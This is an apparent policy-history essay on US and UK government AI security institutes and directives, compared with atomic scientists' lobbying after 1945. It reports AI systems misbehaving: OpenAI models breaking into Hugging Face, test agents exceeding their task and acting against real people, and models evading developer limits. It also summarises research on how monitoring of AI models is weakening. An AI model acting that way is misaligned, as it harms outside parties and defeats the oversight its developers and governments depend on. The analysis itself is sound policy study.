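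The same act requires a different Pentagon team to create a standard way of assessing the department's AI models by June 2027. Basumallik and colleagues found a troubling exception in the rules for major systems, which leave out any system used by fewer than 500 people a year and any used only for research or testing. The most powerful experimental systems may well have few users, and the Hugging Face incident showed that a model can cause trouble during testing.

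### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Trump had been trying to rebrand all AI as "super intelligence", so the name is less significant than it looks. A few days earlier he had hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

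Trump charged the task force with coordinating federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and with protecting and improving Americans' lives. It would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had dismissed predictions of AI disaster as a "doom loop" a month earlier. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent. Half of these people run civilian bodies, and the list of groups to consult would be equally appropriate for a consumer protection agency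 or an intelligence chief.

An intelligence director could help if the task force decided to look for signs that a foreign laboratory had lost control of a model. But Trump's description of the task force's work, as Fortune quotes it, mentions American leadership and public benefit, not keeping AI under human control. The task force does not appear to have published a report by early December 2026, so it is too early to tell how Clayton has interpreted the job.

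### What survived the change of president

NSM-25 stayed formally in force for the first 16 months of Trump's second term, and some of its policies continued after it ended. Voluntary testing of models before release continued through AI companies' agreements with CAISI. The NSA, which Biden had told to build classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, became more important under Trump. Both presidents wanted the armed forces to adopt AI quickly and told security agencies to support research on making it reliable.

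Protecting advanced AI from theft has had the steadiest support. Biden told intelligence agencies to pay more attention to foreign spying on AI companies. Lawfare reports that Congress, in the 2026 defense act, told the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage. Trump then offered willing companies help with vetting staff and securing data centers. Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers had asked for similar help on a much larger scale. Protection against theft is the easiest part of their case for a security agency to accept, because it involves a foreign adversary and doesn't require anyone to slow down.

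Trump dropped other parts of NSM-25, including the instruction to test whether models could act maliciously on their own or build other models that could. CAISI can still run such tests under its agreements with companies, but no published presidential directive now requires it to. Trump also dropped Biden's plan for international rules. NSPM-11 directs the State Department only to work with allies against threats from foreign AI.

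The repeal of associated guidance also seems to have removed Biden's rule, set out in a companion document, that a human must remain involved in any decision by the president to use nuclear weapons. Trump may have restored the rule in the classified annex. In 2026 Congress was considering a law on the subject, which would be harder for a later president to cancel.

So the measures that survived were mostly ones that an agency already had a reason to want. The NSA deals with hacking and intelligence officers deal with spies, but no security agency was responsible for stopping an American company from losing control of its own model. Biden assigned that issue to a civilian institute with suitable expertise, but this left it without a powerful defender when the administration changed.

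### Whether arguments or events drove each step

NSM-25 is the best evidence that the security argument can persuade a president to act without a crisis. Biden's officials planned it for a year and were not responding to an accident or attack. But the success of ChatGPT had convinced them that frontier models mattered, and much of the memorandum is about keeping ahead of competitors. Harris and colleagues had called for licensing, legal liability and emergency powers eight months earlier. NSM-25 includes none of these, although Congress would have had to approve most of them. It is hard to tell from the text who wanted the clause on malicious autonomy.

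Claude Mythos clearly prompted Executive Order 14409. CSIS traces the order to the model, the dates fit, and the order addresses the ability Anthropic had announced, which was breaking into ordinary computers. Advocates had warned about dangerous AI for years, but Trump acted within two months of the announcement. His officials responded to that ability and ignored the broader warnings. The security argument still influenced the result, because people in the administration who feared losing to China helped weaken the order.

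The main causes of NSPM-11 were probably the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and Hegseth's wish to move faster. Klare also credits evidence that advanced models had got around the limits their developers set. That evidence may explain the demand for controllable systems, but the detailed terms about suppliers fit the Anthropic dispute much better. Klare quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, saying in February 2026 that political opinion had moved toward his side "mostly because the capabilities are increasing". Steinhauser had reason to credit his own campaign, so his view that the technology mattered more is worth taking seriously.

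The steering committee is better evidence that persuasion worked. Congress created it before Mythos and the Hugging Face incident, and campaigners supported it. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists it in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. But a committee with no budget is easy for Congress to grant, and the law's attention to adversaries suggests that rivalry with China helped it pass.

The reasons for the Super Intelligence Force are less clear. Trump announced it after AI models broke into other companies' systems over the summer and Jacob Coxon's warning reached a huge audience in September, so public alarm may have encouraged him to be seen doing something. He had also just met the heads of the AI companies, who had their own reasons to prefer a task force and a voluntary accord to a law.

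## How government AI safety institutes turned toward national security

In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced an institute to study a wide range of dangers from AI. The American one, a civilian body that Biden told to test AI models, outlasted his presidency. In 2025 both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names, Britain a few months before the United States, and told them to concentrate on threats to national security. Britain's institute continued to study how people might lose control of AI, but the American one has said much less about the subject.

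### Britain's AI Security Institute

According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would begin by testing models in four areas:

- misuse, such as helping criminals to carry out cyberattacks or obtain weapons
- harm to society, including biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy
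- the strength of the safeguards that companies build into their models
- loss of control, including whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to stop it

The institute was not a regulator. It would not certify any model as safe, and companies would still decide what to release.

National security was part of the plan for the UK's AI safety institute from the beginning. Ministers argued that only a government could run some of the tests, because they required very sensitive knowledge. The institute also inherited an advisory board that included national security figures. But at the launch, the government promised to explore "all the risks", including bias, misinformation and, in the extreme case, humanity losing control completely.

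On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of risks, all of which involve a human culprit. The institute remained in the civilian science department but gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. It would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

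The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle insisted that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security "from the start". Their claims are hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things to test. The AI Safety Institute had also hired an Oxford neuroscientist, Chris Summerfield, to lead its research on AI's effects on society. Freedom of speech had never been one of the four areas. Ministers may have mentioned it to distance the institute from the politics of disinformation, because opponents of work on disinformation often call it censorship.

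Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how AI affects people and society, said he was "deeply concerned" about the decision on bias, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He thought it was unclear whether anyone else in government would take on the work. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle partly addressed this in a statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), which said that other parts of his department dealt with bias and cited a program that funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI.

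Others worried about loss of control. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy organization, feared that the institute would neglect systems that failed on their own while running an electricity grid or a weapon. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) argued that studying only misuse was like checking who is flying a plane without checking whether the plane is safe.

Kyle's statement to Parliament also partly answered this objection. He said that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. This kept loss of control within the institute's remit, although the press release had not listed it among its examples.

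### America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American institute was originally meant to develop standards for testing models, help people verify whether content came from AI, reduce discrimination by algorithms and support AI that protects privacy, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards for industry.

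It moved toward national security under Biden. On November 20, 2024, less than four weeks after he signed NSM-25, the institute set up a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Pentagon's AI office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
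- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health

The institute chairs the group, whose members jointly develop tests and assess risks. They can supply knowledge that a standards body lacks, such as how someone would build a nuclear weapon. NIST listed nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military power as subjects, but did not limit the group to them. Loss of control was not on the list, even though Biden had just told the institute to test whether models could behave maliciously on their own.

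On June 3, 2025, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but he gave CAISI mostly national security tasks. Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would assess rival countries' models, look for hidden backdoors in them and track who was ahead. It would also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

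Lutnick gave no example of the censorship he had in mind. His list does not mention discrimination, privacy or the verification of AI content.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Founding remit, 2023 | Misuse, harm to society, safeguards, loss of control | Testing standards, verification of AI content, discrimination, privacy |
| Added in 2025 | A criminal misuse team, and work with the defence science laboratory | Assessment of rivals' models and of international competition, and opposition to foreign regulation |
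| Kept | Testing for misuse and loss of control | Voluntary standards and agreements with developers, and a home in NIST |
| Dropped or left out | Bias, and any role in questions of free speech | Discrimination, privacy, and verification of AI content |

Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change to the American institute, writing in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that its "core mission" would continue with support from both parties. A month later, Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a real shift away from reducing long-term risks and answering to the public, and toward speed and global competitiveness. Both could be right, because the Trump administration might not have kept the institute if its priorities had stayed the same.

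### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI cannot require a company to hand over a model, so it depends on voluntary agreements. The institute signed its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more on May 5, 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

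The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none. Testers learn more from such a version, because a public chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent even if it could, and somebody may later find a way around the refusal. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through TRAINS, which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The new agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, where officials can use secret information about weapons or an enemy's hacking methods.

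This arrangement works well for testing misuse. Testing for loss of control also requires observing what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm and its normal safeguards are in place, since the safeguards may change its behavior. Access to unreleased models is valuable because models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion may never go on sale. But under a voluntary agreement, a company can choose not to submit such a model.

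NIST's announcement did not break down the 40 evaluations, so we can't tell how many were about a model's own conduct or how many led a company to change something. CAISI has published some results on foreign models. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that CAISI examined the Chinese company DeepSeek's model and found it lacking in accuracy, security and cost efficiency. Only the security finding has much to do with danger, since accuracy and cost matter more to a buyer choosing between American and Chinese products.

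### What happened to research on loss of control

In December 2025, ten months after it dropped "safety" from its name, Britain's institute published its first public overview of two years of testing. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the overview covered hacking, chemistry and biology, as well as AI's autonomous behavior and its influence on people. The institute had therefore kept some of its work on AI's effects on society. That same month it published a study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people, and in June 2026 it released a test of whether models disclose that they are AI when asked.

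Much of the AI Security Institute's recent work on control is about oversight. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which it published in May 2026, introduced a report based on 25 interviews with experts. The report examined whether people would still be able to check models for worrying tendencies before release, watch them in use and investigate when something went wrong.

The institute then tracked the problem in its tests of unreleased models and published the results on December 2, 2026. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) explain that developers now commonly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the other model's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and tries to block harmful steps before they happen. This works only if the monitor can recognize misbehavior. Taylor and colleagues found that several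 properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

This is research on loss of control, because people can't correct a system if they don't notice that it has gone wrong. It also matters to the armed forces. Trump's NSPM-11 requires that officials be able to monitor the AI systems they adopt, and this may become harder to guarantee as models improve.

Britain's AI Security Institute has had its own failure of control. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability in which the institute gave AI agents internet access, as a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and took "sustained action against real people". After reporting the incident in August 2026, the institute paused its most dangerous hacking tests. It tightened internet access, began monitoring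 tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. The National Cyber Security Centre helped, and most testing could resume by October 1. This help was a practical benefit of the institute's ties to the security agencies, since the centre knows how to contain hostile software.

At the end of November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times reports that they also warned that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Burnham quoted their conclusion when he called for an international agreement.

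CAISI's position on loss of control is less clear. Lutnick's list does not mention it, and he asks CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" only in foreign models. But "demonstrable risks" could be read to include it. In June 2025 an official could have said that a model escaping its developer's control was too hypothetical to count. That would be difficult to argue now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face.

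Some of CAISI's other work is related to loss of control. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions an initiative on standards for AI agents, the kind of system most likely to act without supervision. The initiative is meant to help people adopt agents that are secure and work well together. Good security standards could make an agent harder to hijack and might limit what it could reach if it misbehaved, but they wouldn't necessarily reveal whether it was inclined to misbehave. CAISI could also test for that inclination under its agreements with companies or in classified facilities without announcing it, so its published remit is a better guide to what Lutnick wanted than to everything its scientists do.

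### Whether the security label helped

Presenting their work as security may have protected the institutes. Britain's has survived a change of governing party in 2024 and a new prime minister in 2026, and America's survived a president who repealed much of his predecessor's AI policy. Ministers and commerce secretaries find it easier to defend a body that looks for biological weapons than one that looks for biased chatbots, especially when their own party dislikes work on bias.

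Access to companies also grew. The American institute had announced testing agreements with two developers before it was renamed and now has agreements with five. The new name may not be the reason, since the three newest agreements came a month after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos could break into widely used software, and a day after The New York Times reported that the White House was considering an order on testing models before release. Companies may have signed because they expected to be tested anyway and preferred to volunteer. A trade group for software companies praised CAISI for working with industry "on a voluntary basis".

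Funding and staffing would be a better measure of support than a new name, but the figures are largely inconclusive. Britain's institute had 23 technical researchers in early 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of that year, so it was already growing quickly before its name changed. The £500 million that Burnham announced in November 2026 covers defending public services as well as testing AI.

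The other reading is that the label narrowed the institutes' work, and bias is the clearest example. Both governments removed it from what their institutes would examine, and better tests for nerve agents don't help people whom a model treats unfairly. The two countries differ on loss of control. The Center for AI Policy feared that Britain would study only misuse, but that has not happened. Its warning fits Lutnick's list better, even though the American institute never put "security" in its name.

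The difference probably comes more from what ministers asked for than from the word "security". Kyle told Parliament that the models themselves might be dangerous, while Lutnick told CAISI to support American innovation and monitor rivals. The British institute also had a research program on loss of control from its first months, and its scientists could continue that work under a new name. Officials who are told only to work on "security" will usually start with threats from enemies, so an advocate who persuades a government to treat AI as a security matter would be wise to get loss of control written into the remit.

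The turn toward national security may also reduce openness. Britain's institute has published its findings on oversight, but CAISI's move into classified facilities means outsiders may never see some of its results. A civilian institute that justifies its work by national security also risks losing that work to the security agencies, which have a stronger claim to it. A month after CAISI announced its new agreements, Trump's Executive Order 14409 gave the director of the NSA the final decision on which models count as dangerously capable of hacking.

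## What happened when atomic scientists sought influence over the military after 1945

In 1945, Americans argued for the first time over whether civilians or the armed forces should control a dangerous new technology. Many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb wanted to prevent a nuclear arms race. Some lobbied Congress and the public, some advised the government in secret, and some met Soviet scientists privately. They won civilian control of atomic energy and helped bring about two arms control treaties, but they did not stop the arms race.

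| | Aim | Method | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public lobbying, 1945–1946 | Civilian control, open science and an international agreement | Meetings with senators, testimony and publicity | A civilian Atomic Energy Commission | Congress kept wartime secrecy and added background investigations |
| Advice from inside, 1946–1973 | International control, no crash program for the hydrogen bomb, and an end to nuclear tests | Confidential reports and White House committees | A ban on all but underground tests | Advisers could not take their case to the public, and presidents could dismiss them |
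| Contacts across borders, from 1957 | Disarmament | Private conferences with Soviet scientists | Probably some help in limiting missile defenses | Many participants accepted nuclear deterrence, and critics questioned their loyalty |

### The Franck Report

Atomic scientists first made an organized attempt to influence the military before anyone had used the bomb. On June 2, 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton briefed staff at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory on a government committee's plans. The briefing set off "a flurry of activity", according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. Nine days later, seven of the laboratory's scientists finished a secret report for the secretary of war, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), in which they called themselves "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger". They warned of danger both to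 the United States and to every other nation, combining two appeals that now divide people who worry about AI.

Franck and colleagues considered how the United States might protect itself without an agreement. Secrecy would work for a few years at most, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science. Buying up the world's uranium would fail because the Soviet Union was too large to have no uranium of its own. Building more bombs than anyone else would not prevent a surprise attack, and might tempt an outgunned enemy to strike first. The remaining option was to scatter the country's factories and city dwellers so widely that no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking. They knew this was barely practical, but wanted officials to see the alternative to an agreement.

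They argued that if the United States dropped the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would not trust it when it proposed a ban. They suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island instead, in front of representatives of the United Nations. To officials who thought an agreement was hopeless and a race inevitable, they argued that the United States should delay the race to extend its lead, and that using the bomb would start the race by showing everyone that the bomb worked. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar appeal to officials who doubt that AI could escape control.

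Franck and colleagues predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. But their foresight did not help them in 1945, when Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had much better access to senior officials, advised immediate military use, as CERN Courier notes. Because the report was secret, the group could not appeal to the public instead. The report probably first reached a wide audience in May 1946, in a censored version, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data.

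### How scientists defeated the May–Johnson bill

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak more freely, and many of them soon opposed the May–Johnson bill, which members of Congress introduced on October 3, 1945. The bill would have put atomic energy under a commission of soldiers and civilians. Anyone who broke its secrecy rules could have gone to prison for ten years. The Army had helped draft the bill, and Oppenheimer supported it.

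By the end of the month, scientists at the four main Manhattan Project sites had agreed to send representatives to meet senators three times a week, according to the science writer Daniel Garisto. In November they founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. They told politicians and the public that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, that there was no effective defense against it, and that a nuclear arms race would probably destroy civilization. Smith (1965) identifies these as their main points in *A peril and a hope*, the first major history of the movement. President Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November.

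In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill that put civilians in charge and encouraged scientists to share their findings. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, objected to its weak security, the small role it gave the military and its plan to keep atomic weapons in civilian hands, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In February 1946 news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened his side. In April senators added to the bill a committee to represent the military and a broad new category of secret information called "restricted data". The House then added a requirement that the FBI investigate every employee with access to it, according to Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013).

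The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946, put a civilian commission in charge of both the weapons program and peaceful uses of atomic energy. But the scientists had lost most of the argument about secrecy. Even Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb, could no longer receive information about it. Some of the civilian control did not last. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the commission held almost all of the country's nuclear weapons under Truman, but the armed forces held nearly all of them from President Eisenhower's time on. The military still needed the president's authority to use them.

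Several legislators had their own objections to the May–Johnson bill, so the scientists were not solely responsible for defeating it. The scientists also had unusual advantages. The bomb had made them famous, hardly anyone else understood it, and Congress could do what they asked on its own, whereas international control also required the Soviet Union's consent.

Their success suggests that people who want civilians to oversee AI should try to get civilian oversight written into law. Trump could cancel Biden's memorandum on AI with one of his own, but the Atomic Energy Commission got its authority from Congress and kept it until Congress abolished the commission in the 1970s.

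### From the Acheson–Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

Oppenheimer had more success with an official plan for international control. In early 1946 Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked a small group to work out how such control could operate. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was its leading scientist.

The group thought that inspections alone could not enforce a ban on bombs. A government that ran its own uranium mines and processing plants could claim a peaceful purpose and secretly divert material to weapons. The group therefore proposed that an international agency own the mines and the dangerous plants, leaving countries with safer work such as research. Inspectors would no longer have to judge a government's motives, because any country that ran its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules. If a country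 seized the agency's plants, others would have time to respond before it could build many bombs.

Neither Truman nor his secretary of state liked the plan much, but someone leaked it, and people came to regard it as American policy. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishments for countries that broke the rules, and insisted that no country could use a Security Council veto to escape them. The Soviet government relied on its veto because the United States could usually win a vote in the United Nations. It demanded that the United States give up its bombs first, and the talks failed.

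Baruch's changes made an agreement harder to reach, but the original plan might well have failed too. Stalin was already building a bomb and was unlikely to let foreigners run Soviet mines. Scholars whose work Hatz reviews blame the failure on growing hostility between the powers, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. They also point out that proposals that would normally have looked naive were briefly taken seriously because of the shock of the bomb. The scientists had a detailed plan ready at the right time, but they had no say over what Baruch did with it.

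### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's hearing

Oppenheimer also chaired the General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers who advised the new Atomic Energy Commission. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller and others wanted a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The committee met that October to consider the proposal.

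All eight members present advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Nobody yet knew how to make it work, and developing it could divert reactors from producing material for ordinary atomic bombs. Six members wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never build one. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build one. But the committee recommended making more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield.

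The civilian commissioners sided with the committee three to two. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the hydrogen bomb, and so did McMahon, who had been the scientists' best ally in Congress. Truman reportedly asked whether the Soviets could build one, and his advisers said yes. On January 31, 1950, he announced that the work would continue. Civilian control had not led to restraint, because the president and Congress feared falling behind more than the weapon.

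American restraint probably would not have stopped the Soviet Union from building a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen restraint as either a trick or a weakness. But the public could not consider the question properly, because the committee's report remained classified for more than twenty years.

In December 1953 the government suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges included his links with communists before and during the war and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing in the spring of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one against restoring his clearance. The majority officially based its decision on his character and associations, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) connects the end of his advisory career to his advice on the hydrogen bomb. The secretary of energy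 voided the decision in 2022.

Less famous scientists had faced such investigations since the 1940s. Lilienthal, then head of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained in his diary that investigators regarded believing in international control of atomic energy as "derogatory information". The United States had officially proposed international control in 1946, based on Lilienthal's report.

### Science advisers and the 1963 test ban

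The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Eisenhower responded by bringing leading scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Jacobson and Stein call the committee "a new base for scientists" in their history of the test ban talks. Until then, Eisenhower had heard about nuclear testing mainly from Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and from scientists such as Teller, who opposed a ban. The new committee told him that a ban could benefit the United States, which was ahead in weapons design.

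The American government had insisted since 1946 that arms control was worthless without a way to check compliance, as the historian Kai-Henrik Barth explains. This gave physicists a part in the negotiations, because negotiators needed to know whether a country could test nuclear weapons in secret. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva and agreed that a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for almost three years.

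Technical arguments could also work against a test ban. Data from American underground tests suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts in Geneva had thought. Scientists who opposed a ban calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to detect small underground tests, the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban any underground tests.

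Public pressure also contributed to the treaty. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one man died. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project, showed that the United States was greatly understating the radioactivity its tests released. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling began an appeal for a complete ban, and 2,000 American scientists signed it within two weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. John Krige points out in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that the State Department's own history links the treaty's origins to public attention to fallout.

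The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not slow the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after signing it than before. Advisers inside the White House also depended on the president's goodwill. In 1973 Richard Nixon abolished the committee after some members publicly opposed his plans for missile defense and a supersonic airliner.

### Pugwash

Rotblat also helped organize private meetings between scientists from rival countries. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, at the estate of the businessman Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the meeting. They came as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The conferences continued under the village's name and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat in 1995.

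Their influence is clearest in missile defense. In the early 1960s some American scientists worried that defenses against missiles would make nuclear war more likely. They thought each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defenses, and that in a crisis one side might strike first, hoping its defenses could stop whatever missiles the other had left. Soviet scientists tended to see defensive weapons as harmless. The leader of their Pugwash delegation, Mikhail Millionshchikov, was skeptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of the year, after further informal talks.

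The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that such scientists then took the argument to Soviet leaders, some of whom they knew well. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, on which Hendrycks and colleagues modeled their proposal to leave data centers open to attack. In a review of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, Abrams (2001) describes this as part of "a powerful argument" that networks of scientists and doctors changed policy in both countries. Abrams was a sympathetic reader who had helped found one of the doctors' groups that Evangelista praises.

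There is good evidence that Pugwash changed some scientists' minds, but much less about what Soviet leaders heard from them. The leaders could have heard the same argument from American officials. They may also have decided that missile defenses would not work, in which case they gave up little by limiting them. In 1972 Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the missile treaty and the test ban, but he was trying to persuade the government to keep supporting the conferences.

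Later assessments of Pugwash's influence also differ. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, found a fairly strong case that it had influenced international politics, partly because people closely involved in negotiating the 1963 and 1972 treaties gave it credit. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book about the organization, called its impact on world politics "modest".

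Even a modest effect would have been good value. In 1963 the American branch thought it needed $50,000 a year, roughly $400,000 in 2019 money, and in most years it operated on about half that.

A Senate subcommittee investigated the conferences in 1961, and critics called them a communist front. The Soviet and Chinese governments chose their delegates and told them what to say. Western delegates had more freedom, but Krige thinks they were hardly independent. Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser, could be relied on to express views common in Washington without instructions.

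By the 1960s American and Soviet participants were discussing how to make nuclear deterrence more stable. Some Japanese members, who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, thought this betrayed the movement's founding principles. The American scientists might have replied that governments would listen to a proposal for stable deterrence, but neither superpower was willing to disarm.

### Whether access moderated policy or tamed the scientists

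Historians disagree about what the scientists gained by working with governments. Jessica Wang, in a book reviewed in Physics World (*Atomic secrets and the red scare*), argues that they succeeded in 1945 and 1946 because they organized in public. As anticommunism grew, they retreated and negotiated in private for limited goals. This seemed to protect some of them at first, but in the long run they gave up any significant influence over security policy.

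Wang's argument fits the years before Oppenheimer's hearing, the period her book covers. It fits less well after Sputnik, when White House advisers helped bring about the test ban. But many people were angry about fallout at the time, so the test ban is also partly evidence for her view that scientists need public support.

Paul Rubinson is more pessimistic. In *Containing science*, he argues that the government achieved the "consistent defeat of scientists' dissent" across all three strategies. When scientists objected to nuclear weapons on moral grounds, officials questioned their loyalty. When they raised technical objections, officials promoted scientists with opposing technical arguments, as they did over underground tests. At other times the government adopted the critics' arguments for its own purposes.

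Evangelista and Rubinson disagree partly because they use different standards. Rubinson judges the scientists by whether they achieved disarmament, which they did not. Evangelista asks whether particular treaties would have happened without them, which is harder to answer but a fairer test of a small group with little money. By that standard, access seems to have moderated policy on a few issues, especially when public pressure was strong and a president already had reasons to want a deal. But scientists had to keep their requests narrow, and some, like the Pugwash members who adopted deterrence, came to think much as officials did.

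People trying to persuade the Pentagon about AI could find encouragement in Smith's history and a warning in Wang's. The scientists who lobbied for civilian control did not need a clearance to keep making their case. Oppenheimer's influence depended on official trust, and he lost most of that influence when the government revoked his clearance. So it would be risky for AI safety advocates to rely only on private briefings, even if those briefings go well.

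### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The US government owned the bomb, the factories and most of the secrets, so scientists in 1945 argued over which part of the government should control them. Private companies own the most capable AI models and expect to make money from them, so putting a civilian agency in charge of the government's AI would leave those companies free to continue developing their own. Companies can also resist the government in ways that an individual adviser can't. When the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026, the company sued and kept its other customers. Oppenheimer had no comparable way to keep advising on nuclear policy.

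The atomic scientists could also point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki as proof that the bomb worked, and having built it gave them great authority to speak about it. No loss of control of an AI system, including the Hugging Face incident, has had comparable results. Advocates are asking governments to act on a forecast, so their position is closer to that of Franck and his colleagues in June 1945 than to that of the famous scientists who lobbied Congress that fall.

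Another difference is that a nuclear war requires somebody to launch an attack, even if by mistake, while a company could lose control of AI with no enemy involved. The Federation of American Scientists, which the atomic scientists founded, now studies this problem. Its report *Converging Risks* (2026), funded by the Future of Life Institute, uses a standard security formula in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. A bomb fits this formula easily, because the threat is an enemy and the vulnerability is an undefended city. According to the report, poor oversight of very powerful AI could turn the system itself into the threat. Threatening to retaliate against a rival does not prevent that.

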